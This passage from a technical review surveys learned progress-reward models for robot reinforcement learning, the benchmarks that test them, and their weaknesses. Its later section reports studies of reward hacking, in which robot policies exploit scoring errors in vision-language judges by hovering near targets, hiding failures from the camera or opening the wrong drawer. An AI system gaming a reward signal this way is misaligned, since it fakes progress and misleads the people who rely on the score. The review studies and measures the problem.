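| With comparisons, no failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking score more than doubled while the agreement with time hardly changed, so a test on successful videos would not have shown the improvement. Comparisons helped even before the researchers added any failures.

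In real-robot practice, the success rate on a one-stage task rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer's reward and to 55% with RoboReward's. On a two-stage task, it rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. The reward models also determined when an attempt counted as a success. RoboReward often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the wrong behaviour.

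### What an overall judgment leaves open

Suppose a robot lifts a cup, drops it and never picks it up again. A comparison teaches the model that this attempt is worse than a successful one. The scores could be 0 at the start, 0.5 with the cup in the gripper and 0.1 after the drop, or they could be 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Both sets fit the comparison because both end far below a success at 1.0. But if the reward is the change in score, the reward for the drop is −0.4 with the first set and +0.1 with the second.

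RoboReward's scale has a similar gap. If the cup lands back where it started, the final state shows no progress towards the goal, so the attempt scores 1, the same as if the robot had never moved. The score may also fail to reflect a setback in a successful attempt, if the robot drops the cup and recovers.

Robometer's comparisons affect its reward even less directly, because one output of the network picks the better attempt and another gives the progress score. Training the first can affect the second only through the parts of the network they share. Still, in one recorded attempt, Robometer's score dropped sharply when the robot let go of a marker, while RoboReward's stayed high. This may be because the frame labels in Robometer's rewound clips do fall.

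An experiment by Tian and colleagues suggests that the timing matters most for subtle failures. They asked GPT-5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to score robot videos after showing it different examples of failure. Written descriptions of failures hardly helped. Adding videos of real failures improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking up objects. On pouring and tool use, the model improved only when the examples also had a score for each frame, and then by about 10%. GPT-5 itself produced the frame scores, and the researchers kept the sets whose totals matched a human preference.

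### Marking stalls, losses and recoveries

In *Event2Reward*, Nie and colleagues turn their event labels, which give the direction of a change in progress but not its size, into limits on the model's scores. Write pₜ for the score of a frame during the event, pₐ for the score of a reference frame from before it and pᵣ for the score after a recovery. The notation [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The four kinds of event have these losses:

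- **Stall:** [|pₜ − pₐ| − 0.02]₊²
- **Loss and recovery:** [pₜ − min(pₐ, pᵣ) + m]₊²
- **No further progress before the recording ends:** [pₜ − pₐ]₊²
- **Loss without recovery:** [pₜ − pₐ + 0.1]₊²

The margin m is 0.1, or half the lower of the two reference scores if that is smaller.

Suppose the robot is carrying the cup to a shelf, drops it on the table and picks it up again. The model scores the three moments 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55. The loss for the fallen cup is (0.58 − 0.55 + 0.1)² = 0.0169, and it reaches zero once the cup's score is 0.45 or lower. If the robot never picked the cup up, the loss would be (0.58 − 0.60 + 0.1)² = 0.0064 and would reach zero at a score of 0.50 or lower. This part of the training treats the reference scores as fixed, so it changes only the score of the fallen cup.

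The margin of 0.1 is a minimum, so the model can learn a larger drop. ReSTEP's error labels instead set the exact size of each drop based on the length of the mistake.

To find the events, Nie and colleagues started with 99,198 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592, of which 46,958 were failures. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, went through each recording twice, first to find possible events and then to fix their timing. For the RoboArena recordings, a third reviewer examined all 1,370 cases in which the model's labels conflicted with independent human labels or information was missing. The reviewer supported the human label in 1,079 cases and the model's in 230. Of 800 audited recordings on which the human and model labels agreed, 26 needed correction. The final labels therefore seem fairly reliable, but the model's labels alone would have been noticeably worse.

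### Local relations against whole-attempt preferences

The most direct test of the idea holds the data fixed and changes the kind of judgment. Nie and colleagues trained a network on time labels from clean successes, then made several reward models by continuing to train copies of it with different labels. The versions trained with preferences and with relations could draw on the same 2,559 extra attempts, a mixture of failures and flawed successes. Policies practised four simulated household tasks with each reward, five times per task. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of practice and the rate at the end.

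| Labels in continued training | Average during practice | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 19.6% | 46.1% |
| Time and whole-attempt preferences | 19.4% | 46.9% |
| Time and local relations | 36.7% | 74.7% |
| Time, with the relation loss switched off | 19.1% | 53.0% |
| Local relations only | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| No learned reward, only a reward for success | 14.9% | 27.1% |

Adding preferences to time labels brought no improvement here, even though the model had learned the preferences well enough to pick the successful attempt in 95% of new pairs. The versions with and without the relation loss sampled clips in the same way, so the choice of clips doesn't explain the gain from that loss.

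This is good evidence that knowing when progress changed matters more for a shaping reward than knowing which attempt was better, but the researchers trained each reward model only once, and the five repetitions cover only the policy's practice. On the 46 failed attempts with a lasting loss, the relations raised the share of later frames with a lower score from 42% to 54%, so the model still missed the loss in almost half of the comparisons.

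### Results in simulation and on real robots

The full version of Event2Reward uses a newer network and far more data. Nie and colleagues tested it on 40 tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation problems in four groups. They adapted Event2Reward and Robometer to each group with the same 200 recordings. Robo-Dopamine, the multi-camera progress model of Tan and colleagues, used one demonstration per task. Each policy then learned corrections to a base policy that already had some skill.

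| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 36.8% | 47.4% | 66.4% | 26.8% | 44.4% |
| Robo-Dopamine | 36.7% | 57.6% | 64.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| Robometer | 34.0% | 60.6% | 56.4% | 40.9% | 48.0% |
| Event2Reward | 46.9% | 72.2% | 76.3% | 54.6% | 62.5% |

Event2Reward outperforms the success reward by 18.16 percentage points on average. Robometer's reward led to worse policies than the success reward in two of the four groups, so adding a learned progress score does not always help.

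The large collection of labelled recordings may account for only a small part of the lead. When the researchers skipped the training stage that uses it but kept the adaptation to the target tasks, success on the Object group fell only from 72.2% to 70.1%. Average success over the whole of practice fell by 3.4 points (95% interval −2.5 to 9.2), so the true effect could be zero. Both versions had learned from events in the target tasks, which suggests that a few labelled setbacks from the task at hand can provide much of the benefit.

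Such labels take little time to make. For each task on real Franka arms, the researchers adapted Event2Reward and Robometer with five clean successes and five flawed attempts, and marking the events in the five flawed attempts took about a minute. Three tasks involved inserting a plug, a memory module or a network cable. In the others, the robot stacked bowls, pressed buttons in order or put a cabbage, an ear of corn and a pepper on a plate.

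After 30 minutes of practice, including resets, the average success rates were:

| Reward | Insertion | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

Each figure covers three tasks, with three training runs per task and 20 attempts per run. The lead over Robometer is much larger on insertion, and the two methods tied on bowl stacking. A person still judged success in every condition, and the learned scores only added potential-based shaping to that judgment.

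### How much still depends on time

None of the three methods that score individual frames has given up normalized time.

| Method | Failures in the training data | Use of time labels |
|---|---|---|
| ReWiND | Reversed successes | Every frame of a video that matches its instruction |
| RoboReward | Relabelled and clipped successes, real failures | None, though clips end at set fractions of a video |
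| Robometer | Reversed successes, real failures | Every frame of successful demonstrations and reversed clips |
| Event2Reward | Real stalls, losses and recoveries | All of the first training stage, then successes without marked events |

Event2Reward needs them to set the scale, but RoboReward doesn't because it gives only one score per attempt. When Nie and colleagues continued training with relations alone, the model ordered frames around a loss better than any other version, at 59%. But its scores varied by only 0.002 within an attempt, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is far too little to guide a robot.

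The formulas suggest that the scores collapsed because none of the four losses raises the score of a finished task, which only the time labels do. Three of the losses can only lower a score, and the fourth, for stalls, only keeps it near its reference.

Event2Reward uses these labels more selectively than ReWiND or Robometer, because it gives relations instead to a successful attempt with a marked stall or setback. This protects the later training from some of the distortion that pauses cause, but not the first stage, which uses time labels for all of its about 20,000 hours of robot demonstrations and human video. The first stage also reverses frames to train an additional output to recognize falling progress.

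## Vision-language models as progress estimators, and how they are tested

Event2Reward needed a few recordings of each new task, and most other methods needed many more. A vision-language model pretrained on images and text from the web can describe a folded towel or a half-empty dish rack, so researchers have tried using such models to estimate progress on tasks for which they have no demonstrations. New tasks rarely come with progress labels, so the most common test compares the estimates with the order of the frames. This test relies on the monotonicity assumption, even if researchers didn't use that assumption to train the model.

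### Scoring frames in a random order

Ma, Hejna and colleagues found that when a vision-language model is given a whole video in order and asked how complete the task is at each frame, it tends to produce steadily rising percentages for every video, however well the robot is doing. They suspect that the order itself prompts this, because these models learn from videos played in their normal order.

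Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), removes that cue:

1. Reduce the video to 30 frames and shuffle them.
2. Give the model a description of the task and the true first frame. Without this anchor, the direction of time could be ambiguous, since many videos look just as plausible backwards.
3. Ask for a percentage for each frame in turn. The model has access to the other frames and to its own earlier answers, which helps it keep to one scale.
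4. Put the frames and their scores back in the original order.

GVL needs no training on robot data. For a difficult task, a user can add shuffled frames from another video to the prompt as an example, with each frame's normalized time given as the correct percentage. The example can show the same task, a different task or a person instead of a robot.

### How a clock gets a perfect score

To test GVL on datasets without progress labels, the researchers introduced Value-Order Correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the time order of the frames. If all n frames have different scores, it is

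VOC = 1 − 6 Σ dₜ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dₜ is the rank of frame t by score minus its position in the video. VOC is 1 if the scores rise throughout and −1 if they fall throughout.

In the following five-frame video, a robot drops a cup, grasps it again and puts it on a shelf. The clock outputs normalized time regardless of what the frames show.

| Frame | What it shows | True progress | Rank by true progress | Clock |
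|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cup on the table | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Cup held above the shelf | 0.8 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Cup dropped, a little nearer the shelf | 0.1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Cup grasped again | 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | Cup on the shelf | 1 | 5 | 1 |

An estimator that outputs true progress has rank differences of 0, 2, −1, −1 and 0. Their squares add up to 6, so its VOC is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. The clock's VOC is 1. If the reward is the change in score, the correct estimator gives a reward of −0.7 for dropping the cup, and the clock gives +0.25.

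Without the drop, both would have a VOC of 1, so VOC can't distinguish them on clean recordings, and it gives the clock a higher score on recordings with mistakes. *ProcVLM* (2026) calculates VOC only on successful attempts, but the cup video is a successful attempt too. The benchmark in *HELP* (2026) limits VOC to expert recordings and also measures rank correlation with progress labels. On that measure, the correct estimator scores 1 and the clock scores 0.7.

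Shuffling the frames gives GVL some protection against a misleadingly high VOC, because a model that doesn't know their order can't estimate progress from elapsed time alone. When Ma, Hejna and colleagues left the frames in order, VOC rose, but successful and failed attempts received similar scores. A high VOC is therefore better evidence of accurate progress estimates for GVL than for a method that receives the frames in order.

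### GVL across robot datasets

The main test used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, on 20 recordings from each of the 50 datasets in Open X-Embodiment. VOC was clearly positive for most recordings. When goals were described in words, LIV's embedding distances ordered the frames no better than chance. On RT-1, a large set of recordings made by people operating robots, GVL had an average VOC of 0.74. Asking about one frame at a time gave a VOC of −0.08 on part of the same data, so showing the model the frames together matters a great deal.

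Performance was worse on longer tasks. On 250 household tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress or removing gears from a board, the median VOC was only 0.12. Adding one example of the same task to the prompt raised the median to 0.37, and on a smaller group of tasks, performance kept improving with up to five examples.

The researchers also treated a low VOC as a sign of a bad recording. In simulation, they classed attempts with a VOC below 0.5 as failures and were right 71% of the time, compared with 62% when they asked the model directly whether the robot had succeeded. But a low VOC can mean either a poor recording or a poor estimator. GVL scored −0.01 on DROID, a large household dataset, which Ma, Hejna and colleagues attribute to bad camera angles and hidden objects. A later model trained on DROID scored 0.92 there, so the recordings can't fully explain GVL's low score.

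### The probability of "True"

GVL works much less well with openly available models. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suggest that these models understand the video well enough but are bad at writing numbers. Their method needs no written answer. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The researchers write a prompt stating that the robot in the video completes the task, ask whether this is true, and read off the probability of the token "True". The score after t frames is

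rₜ = log P("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction)

This is 0 if the model is certain of "True" and about −2.3 if it gives "True" a 10% chance. Repeating the question with more and more of the video produces a progress curve. The researchers also tried scoring progress by the probability of the instruction itself, which worked less well. They suspect this is because an apple on the table makes the word "apple" likely whether or not the robot has peeled it.

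On 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, TOPReward had an average VOC of 0.874 with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.218 for GVL with the same model. The comparison favours TOPReward because its video clips are given in order and get longer, while GVL has to work out the order. The increasing length of the clips could by itself raise TOPReward's score.

The score also depends on how the question is formatted. Wrapping the prompt in Qwen3-VL-8B's chat template cut VOC from 0.945 to 0.500 on three sets of recordings, with the same videos and question. Google's interface requires such a template, which may be why TOPReward did worse than GVL with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.430 against 0.572).

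### Comparing before and after

Neither GVL nor TOPReward trains the model. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do, with labels from time order, in *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning*. Their model, VLAC, compares two images of a task and outputs a positive number if the second shows more progress and a negative number if it shows less. It learned from more than 3,000 hours of human video and about 1,200 hours of robot recordings. For frame i of a T-frame recording and another frame Δ steps later, the label is

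c = Δ/(T − i)

The label is the share of the remaining time that passes between the two frames. In a 100-frame recording, going from frame 20 to frame 60 uses up 40 of the remaining 80 frames, so the label is 0.5. Going back from frame 60 to frame 20 is a change of −40 frames, and 40 frames remain after frame 60, so the label is −1. To update a running total v, the researchers add c(1 − v), where c is the predicted label. Starting from 0.2, a prediction of 0.5 brings the total to 0.6.

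Large losses of progress late in a task get extreme labels. Going back from frame 80 to frame 20 gives −60/20 = −3. *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026) instead divides a loss by the progress already made, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 becomes −0.75. This keeps labels between −1 and 1 and the running total between 0 and 1.

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues corrected for weaknesses in time labels in two ways. They set the label to 0 when two images differ by less than 1%, so the model doesn't learn to count standing still as progress. Fumbling still counts as progress, because it changes the image. They also paired 5% of the samples with the wrong instruction and labelled those samples 0.

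VLAC was tested on videos played forwards and backwards. The backward test helps identify a model that only tracks elapsed time, which would score 1 forwards and −1 backwards. On videos of human hands, a version trained without the Ego4D videos scored 0.58 forwards and −0.41 backwards, so its output tended to rise in both directions. The forward score alone would not have revealed this. The full model scored 0.05 forwards and 0.48 backwards on the same videos, and 0.44 and 0.78 with an example in the prompt. On familiar robot data, it scored above 0.9 in both directions.

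### Models asked to reason about progress

A language model can also write out its reasoning before giving a number. *ProgressLM* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps, using 3,325 images from 240 robot recordings. The prompt contains a demonstration, given as pictures or written steps with progress marked, and one image from partway through the task. In the reasoning version, the model finds the step most like the image, decides whether the image comes before or after that step, and then gives a percentage.

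The table shows some of the results for demonstrations in pictures. Error is a normalized measure of how far the percentages are from the labels, so lower is better. Order is the rank correlation with the labels, multiplied by 100.

| Model | Error, direct answer | Error, with reasoning | Order, direct answer | Order, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18.9 | 18.3 | 89.4 | 89.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 27.0 | 24.5 | 60.0 | 78.2 |
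| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.0 | 44.8 | 33.7 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.2 | 40.5 | 32.8 | 30.9 |
| ProgressLM-3B, trained to reason | – | 13.8 | – | 90.1 |

The reasoning prompt helped one large model a lot, hardly affected GPT-5 and increased the error of the two small models. Training made a much bigger difference. ProgressLM-3B, which is Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained on 45,000 examples of other tasks, had less than half the original model's error. Some of that gain may come from learning the labelling scheme, since the training and test labels both rise linearly between steps.

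The untrained models had other problems that matter for a reward. Many repeated a few answers, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, so a robot could make progress without changing its score. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's order score fell from 83.9 to 50.7 when the image came from a different camera than the demonstration. When the image didn't match the demonstration, the correct answer was "not applicable", but most models gave a percentage.

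*ARS* (2026) uses language models in a more structured way. One agent lists the events in a video, separate checks verify what happened and when, and the agent then draws a progress curve from the verified events. When the robot loses progress, the curve can fall but still reflect the parts of the task that remain done.

The four main methods use time order in different places:

| Method | In training | In the input | In testing |
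|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | No, though examples in the prompt have time labels | Shuffled, except for the first frame | VOC |
| TOPReward | No | Frames in order, in longer and longer clips | VOC and errors against labelled steps |
| VLAC | Yes, as the label | Two images, in either order | VOC, forwards and backwards |
| ProgressLM | Yes, between labelled steps | One image and an ordered demonstration | Labels that follow time between steps |

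### What other tests measure

The clock is also a useful yardstick for other tests, because any test that it passes can't show that a model uses the picture.

| Test | How the clock does | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| VOC on clean successes | Perfectly | Whether the model uses the picture |
| Calibration: are the numbers right? | Well, if the work proceeds at a steady pace | Whether the score responds to brief losses |
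| Wrong instruction | Fails, since its score doesn't change | Whether the model tracks progress or only recognizes objects |
| Setbacks | Fails, since its score never falls | Whether the score is right during the rest of the task |
| Telling success from failure | Fails, since every attempt ends at 1 | When the attempt went wrong |
| Training a policy | Depends on how the score becomes a reward | Whether the score caused the improvement |

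**Order and calibration.** VOC uses only the order of the scores, so inaccurate scores can still do well on it. In the cup example, scores of 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 put the frames in the right order of progress, but their average error is 0.45. Answering 0.5 for every frame gives a smaller average error, 0.34, but contains no information about progress. Among real models, GPT-5 nearly matched ProgressLM-3B on order, but its error was more than a third higher.

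Chen, Harrison and colleagues replaced the instruction for 150 successful videos with one from another task. The average log-probability of "True" fell from −1.68 to −5.04, so TOPReward responds to the instruction. They also scored the final videos of 20 tasks with all 20 instructions and measured how strongly each video matched its own instruction. Random matching would give 0.05. The table compares these results with other tests of the same estimators, including Robometer, which was trained on robot data. For success detection, the measure is the chance that a successful attempt scores higher than a failed one.

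| Estimator | VOC, Open X-Embodiment | Average error, same data | Match with instruction | Success detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.874 | 0.163 | 0.420 | 0.939 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.890 | 0.191 | 0.376 | 0.965 |
| Robometer | 0.838 | 0.180 | 0.149 | 0.930 |

The larger Qwen model is best at ordering frames and detecting success, but has the highest average error. Robometer's VOC is close to the others, but its match with the instruction is much weaker. TOPReward's results here are strong, but the instruction test uses only complete videos, so it can't show whether the score rises during an attempt because of the robot's work or because the clip is getting longer.

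**Setbacks.** *ProcVLM* tests progress estimates on failed attempts by comparing the frame where predicted progress first peaks with the moment a human annotator marked as the start of the failure. The clock always peaks at the last frame, so if an attempt goes wrong 40% of the way through, the clock is off by 60% of the video.

Liu, Du and colleagues also test recoveries. Their benchmark, RoboValue, contains 2,792 test recordings of 35 tasks. Some recordings start with the same error and then continue in one of three ways: the robot fixes the error, tries to fix it and fails, or carries on regardless. A good score should rise again only in the first case, so a model can't pass by treating any corrective movement as a recovery. Some models that did well on forward progress, and even on remembering repeated actions, responded badly when progress was lost. Models that judged the task and its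 progress well still had trouble recognizing a successful recovery.

The newest benchmark isolates the cues that usually accompany success. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, labelled 1,117 videos of real robots and compared 27 estimators on four kinds of case:

- The robot makes the right movement but it has no effect.
- The object goes to the wrong place, or the robot breaks some other condition of the task.
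- The robot achieves something and then loses it.
- The camera view that would settle the matter is missing.

The best final scores were good enough for choosing between whole attempts. Scores during an attempt tracked how much of it had elapsed more closely than the state of the task, and no estimator indicated that the decisive view was missing. RoboReward filtered finished attempts well but was the worst at detecting lost progress, so it would be the worst choice for penalizing a drop when it happens.

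*Robo2Process* (2026) tests 16 models for such mismatches, using 12 kinds of question about robot videos. The models' skill at putting events in order was almost uncorrelated with their skill at a related test of temporal priority. But most of the models without special training scored close to chance on both tests, so the differences between them could be mostly noise, which would hide a real connection.

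One way to test a progress estimator is to train a policy with its scores as the reward. The robot's success matters most in the end, but it also depends on exploration, the policy's design and how the robot resets between attempts, according to a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues. In an experiment by Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, VLAC supplied the reward and decided when a task was finished. Success on four real-robot tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. Every version they compared used the same reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much VLAC contributed.

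Ma, Hejna and colleagues trained a policy to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those followed by a larger rise in GVL's score. The table shows successes out of 10 on a real two-armed robot, with partial credit on some tasks.

| Task | VOC | Plain imitation | Weighted by GVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over a banana | 0.73 | 5 | 7 |
| Fold a dress | 0.66 | 7 | 7 |
| Close a laptop | 0.59 | 6.5 | 9 |
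| Put a bowl in a rack | 0.57 | 6 | 7 |
| Hand over a pen | 0.43 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Remove gears | 0.19 | 7 | 4.67 |
| Open a drawer | 0.09 | 6 | 4 |

The researchers see a clear link between VOC and improvement. The two tasks with a VOC below 0.2 got worse, so a very low VOC seems to be a useful warning. Among the other five, a higher VOC didn't reliably bring a larger gain, and with 10 trials per task most of the differences are small. A clock would have the highest VOC but bring no improvement, because it rises steadily and so gives every action the same weight.

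For the same reason, gains from this kind of weighting are some evidence that a score reflects more than elapsed time. In all six tasks that Chen, Harrison and colleagues tried, weighting by TOPReward improved on plain imitation, raising the total from 28.7 to 40.7 points out of 60. Both experiments applied the scores only to recorded demonstrations, in which a person operated the robot, so the robot could not exploit errors in the scores.

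## Agents that raise the progress score without doing the task

A progress score used only to weight recorded demonstrations is never applied to states that the robot found for itself. In reinforcement learning, the robot chooses where to go and gets more reward in states with high scores. If some of those scores are too high, the robot may learn to seek out those states instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Waiting near the goal or moving back and forth can also earn reward even when every score is correct, but this section covers behaviour that depends on scoring errors.

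### How practice finds the errors

The problem develops in four steps:

1. Training fits the score to the demonstrations. The loss covers only those frames, so it puts few limits on the score anywhere else.
2. A new policy acts almost at random and soon reaches states that no demonstrator visited. This mismatch between the states in training and the states in use is called distribution shift.
3. Some of the new states have scores that are too low, and others have scores that are too high. Learning makes actions more likely when high scores follow them, so the policy drops the underrated states and returns to the overrated ones.
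4. Further practice takes place around the overrated states, where the policy may find even larger errors.

In a test on recorded video, how much an error adds to the average depends on how often that kind of state appears in the recordings. If one frame in 1,000 has a score of 0.9 when the true progress is 0.1, that adds 0.0008 to the average error, which is too little to notice. But a policy that learns to stay in that state gets the wrong score at almost every step.

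A robot that picks the option with the highest progress score can end up with an overrated one, even if the scoring errors are zero on average. Suppose the options are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The robot's choice is then overrated by an average of 0.12 with 5 options and 0.22 with 50.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows a similar effect in a robot that isn't learning. At each decision, a vision-language-action model proposes N short sequences of actions. A verifier predicts where each would lead and scores the result for safety and progress, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. The researchers rescored the chosen actions with an accurate simulator. In one example, raising N from 5 to 50 kept increasing the verifier's score while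 the accurate score fell, so the overrated options were worse than the ones they displaced.

Liang and colleagues compared 27 estimators and conclude that a reward has to be more accurate the harder a robot optimizes against it. A reward used to sort finished attempts only has to put them in the right order, but a policy in training can learn to reach any state where the score is wrong.

### Where wrong scores come from

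States missing from the demonstrations are the simplest source of error. In Rank2Reward's maze, for example, the ranking network gave high scores to regions that no demonstrator had entered.

Appearance shortcuts can produce errors even in ordinary-looking images. In every successful demonstration of opening a drawer, the gripper reaches the handle shortly before the drawer opens. A model can fit these videos by rewarding a gripper beside the handle, whether or not the drawer moves. A check for unfamiliar images might not catch this mistake. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues report, for example, that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, gave the maximum score to an attempt to put a toy monkey on a towel, although the robot ended up still holding the monkey above the towel.

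Other errors occur when the camera hardly shows an event. A latch may release between two frames, or the gripper may hide the object it is supposed to be holding. The model may then miss real progress or register a success that never happened. A robot can exploit the second error by blocking the camera's view of the object. Training on failed attempts can teach a model that a gripper near an object isn't necessarily holding it, but if the image doesn't show whether the gripper is holding the object, the robot needs another camera or sensor.

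### Forty tasks without a true reward

Schroeder and colleagues ran the broadest test of whether policies exploit learned scores. Their model, SOLE-R1, is a version of the open vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. At each step it receives the instruction, the first frame, the latest frames and its previous estimate. It writes a short explanation of what has changed and whether the change helped, then gives a progress score between −100 and 100.

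The model first learns to imitate written explanations and progress labels. The progress number is only a small part of each answer, so a second stage of training uses reinforcement learning to reward accurate numbers. The reward falls exponentially with the size of the error.

The test covered 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot arm. Every policy began with random actions and trained only on predicted progress, without demonstrations or any signal of true success. Policies trained with SOLE-R1 reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks, compared with seven for GPT-5 and five for Gemini. Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND produced almost no success outside Meta-World. Their rewards worked well in some earlier experiments, but the policies in those experiments had a success signal or already had some skill.

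For all the models, an attempt counted as a success if it met the condition at any moment, so a robot that lifted a can and then dropped it still passed.

To find out why policies failed, Schroeder and colleagues plotted perceived success against true success for each task. Perceived success is the highest progress the model predicted during an attempt, averaged over attempts. True success is the highest true reward during an attempt, averaged the same way. If perceived success was high and true success was low, they classified the failure as reward hacking. If both were low, the score was probably too flat or noisy for the policy to learn from.

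Most failures with GPT-5 and the Gemini models came from reward hacking, while most with SOLE-R1 came from a weak signal. The measure may overstate hacking somewhat, because one badly misjudged frame per attempt is enough to make perceived success high.

The researchers also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and assigned each failure to its main cause. The table shows the share of each model's failures due to each cause.

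| Main cause | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Object's state unclear in the image | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Rewarded an appearance that usually goes with success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Reported a success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

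GPT-5 and the Gemini models sometimes treated a hidden object as lifted, or a gripper near an object as holding it. Policies learned to arrange the scene to cause these mistakes.

With SOLE-R1, a robot that failed was more likely to hover near an object, tap a handle repeatedly or grasp again and again while its score stayed low. The model sometimes failed to detect real progress, such as a button press that changed only a few pixels. It tended to give a low score when it could not determine whether an object was in the gripper or fully inserted. This makes the score harder to exploit, but it also withholds reward from near misses that could help the policy learn.

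SOLE-R1 sometimes gave credit when the robot only looked as if it was making progress, such as when its gripper was close to a handle it hadn't pulled, though these scores were usually moderate. The training labels may contribute to the problem. In simulation, they combine the gripper's distance from the object with the object's distance from its goal, so moving towards an untouched object counts as progress. Because the reward is the score itself, the robot can collect that partial credit at every step.

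### What failed attempts added

Schroeder and colleagues also retrained SOLE-R1 with parts of its training removed. In the most relevant test, they took out the simulated attempts with random mistakes, leaving only expert recordings and clips of those recordings with some frames reversed. The full training set spreads its failures evenly over the stages of each task, so it includes many attempts in which the gripper reaches an object but doesn't grasp it.

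Without those attempts, reward hacking increased substantially. Policies learned to raise the score by hovering near the target, lining objects up without finishing the task, or hiding a failure from the camera. This result supports Tian and colleagues' argument against relying on altered successes. It is also more direct evidence than the tests of ReWiND's scores, because policies trained against both versions of the reward. Schroeder and colleagues show the result only in a plot, so the size of the increase is hard to judge.

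Removing general training on spatial relations and changes between images also increased hacking. Removing the written explanations instead made the score flatter and noisier, and more policies failed because they had too little to learn from.

The researchers were testing their own model, SOLE-R1, and the comparison with other models was uneven. SOLE-R1 received images from an external camera and a wrist camera, while GPT-5 and Gemini received only the external view because that had worked best for them on ten simple tasks. Only Gemini's prompt included an instruction to avoid overestimating progress, and policies exploited its scores anyway. On the real arm, the other models scored half as many frames, and each task had only one training run.

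These differences probably don't explain the whole gap between 24 and 7 tasks, but a test by another group would be more convincing. The versions of SOLE-R1 with parts removed are easier to compare, because they shared a base model and training procedure.

### When success and failure rise together

A policy can improve despite reward hacking. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but sometimes opened the upper one. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes, in percentage points, after training with different rewards.

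| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer's predicted success | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's predicted progress, with a cost per step | +5.7 | +11.1 |

Only the last reward uses a progress score. With that reward, an attempt also ends when Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 60%. In a separate set of attempts, the estimate exceeded 60% in 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the successes.

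The problem carried over to a real arm. In 120 trials, the starting policy opened the wrong drawer 8.3% of the time. After training in simulation with Robometer's predicted success as the reward, the rate was 24.2%, compared with 10.0% after training with the true reward. Success rose with both rewards, so the success rate alone would not have revealed the problem.

A standard accuracy test would have missed it too. When Luo and colleagues compared successes with failures from the starting policy, Robometer gave the success a higher score 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong drawer, the figure was only 54%, close to chance. But about five-sixths of the failures were of other kinds, usually with little progress, and Robometer ranked those below successes about 91% of the time. These easy comparisons dominate the overall figure:

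(0.17 × 0.54) + (0.83 × 0.91) ≈ 0.85

Both outcomes became more common because their average scores, 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, were above the 0.32 average over all attempts. Suppose training maximizes the reward r minus a penalty of strength β for departing from the starting policy. Under the best policy, the probability of each attempt is then its starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

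As a rough example, suppose every attempt has the average score for its outcome, which is about 0.18 for the other failures, and β is 0.5. Success then rises from 17% to 30%, the wrong drawer rises from 14% to 23%, and other failures fall from 69% to 47%. The wrong drawer becomes more common because it scores better than most of the attempts it replaces, even though it scores slightly worse than success.

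A policy that optimizes the score harder comes to produce mostly the highest-scoring outcomes. In two runs with a more restricted policy, those outcomes were failures involving the wrong drawer, and the success rate fell.

Luo and colleagues applied the same rule to a task in which a robot had to stack a particular cube but could pick up a decoy instead. They correctly predicted that Robometer would encourage the mistake in one of three arrangements. The share of wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell to zero in the other two.

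The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in one attempt out of seven, so these failures don't fit the usual explanation that the policy has reached unusual states. Robometer detected that a drawer had opened but didn't reliably distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one.

### Success judges that are too generous

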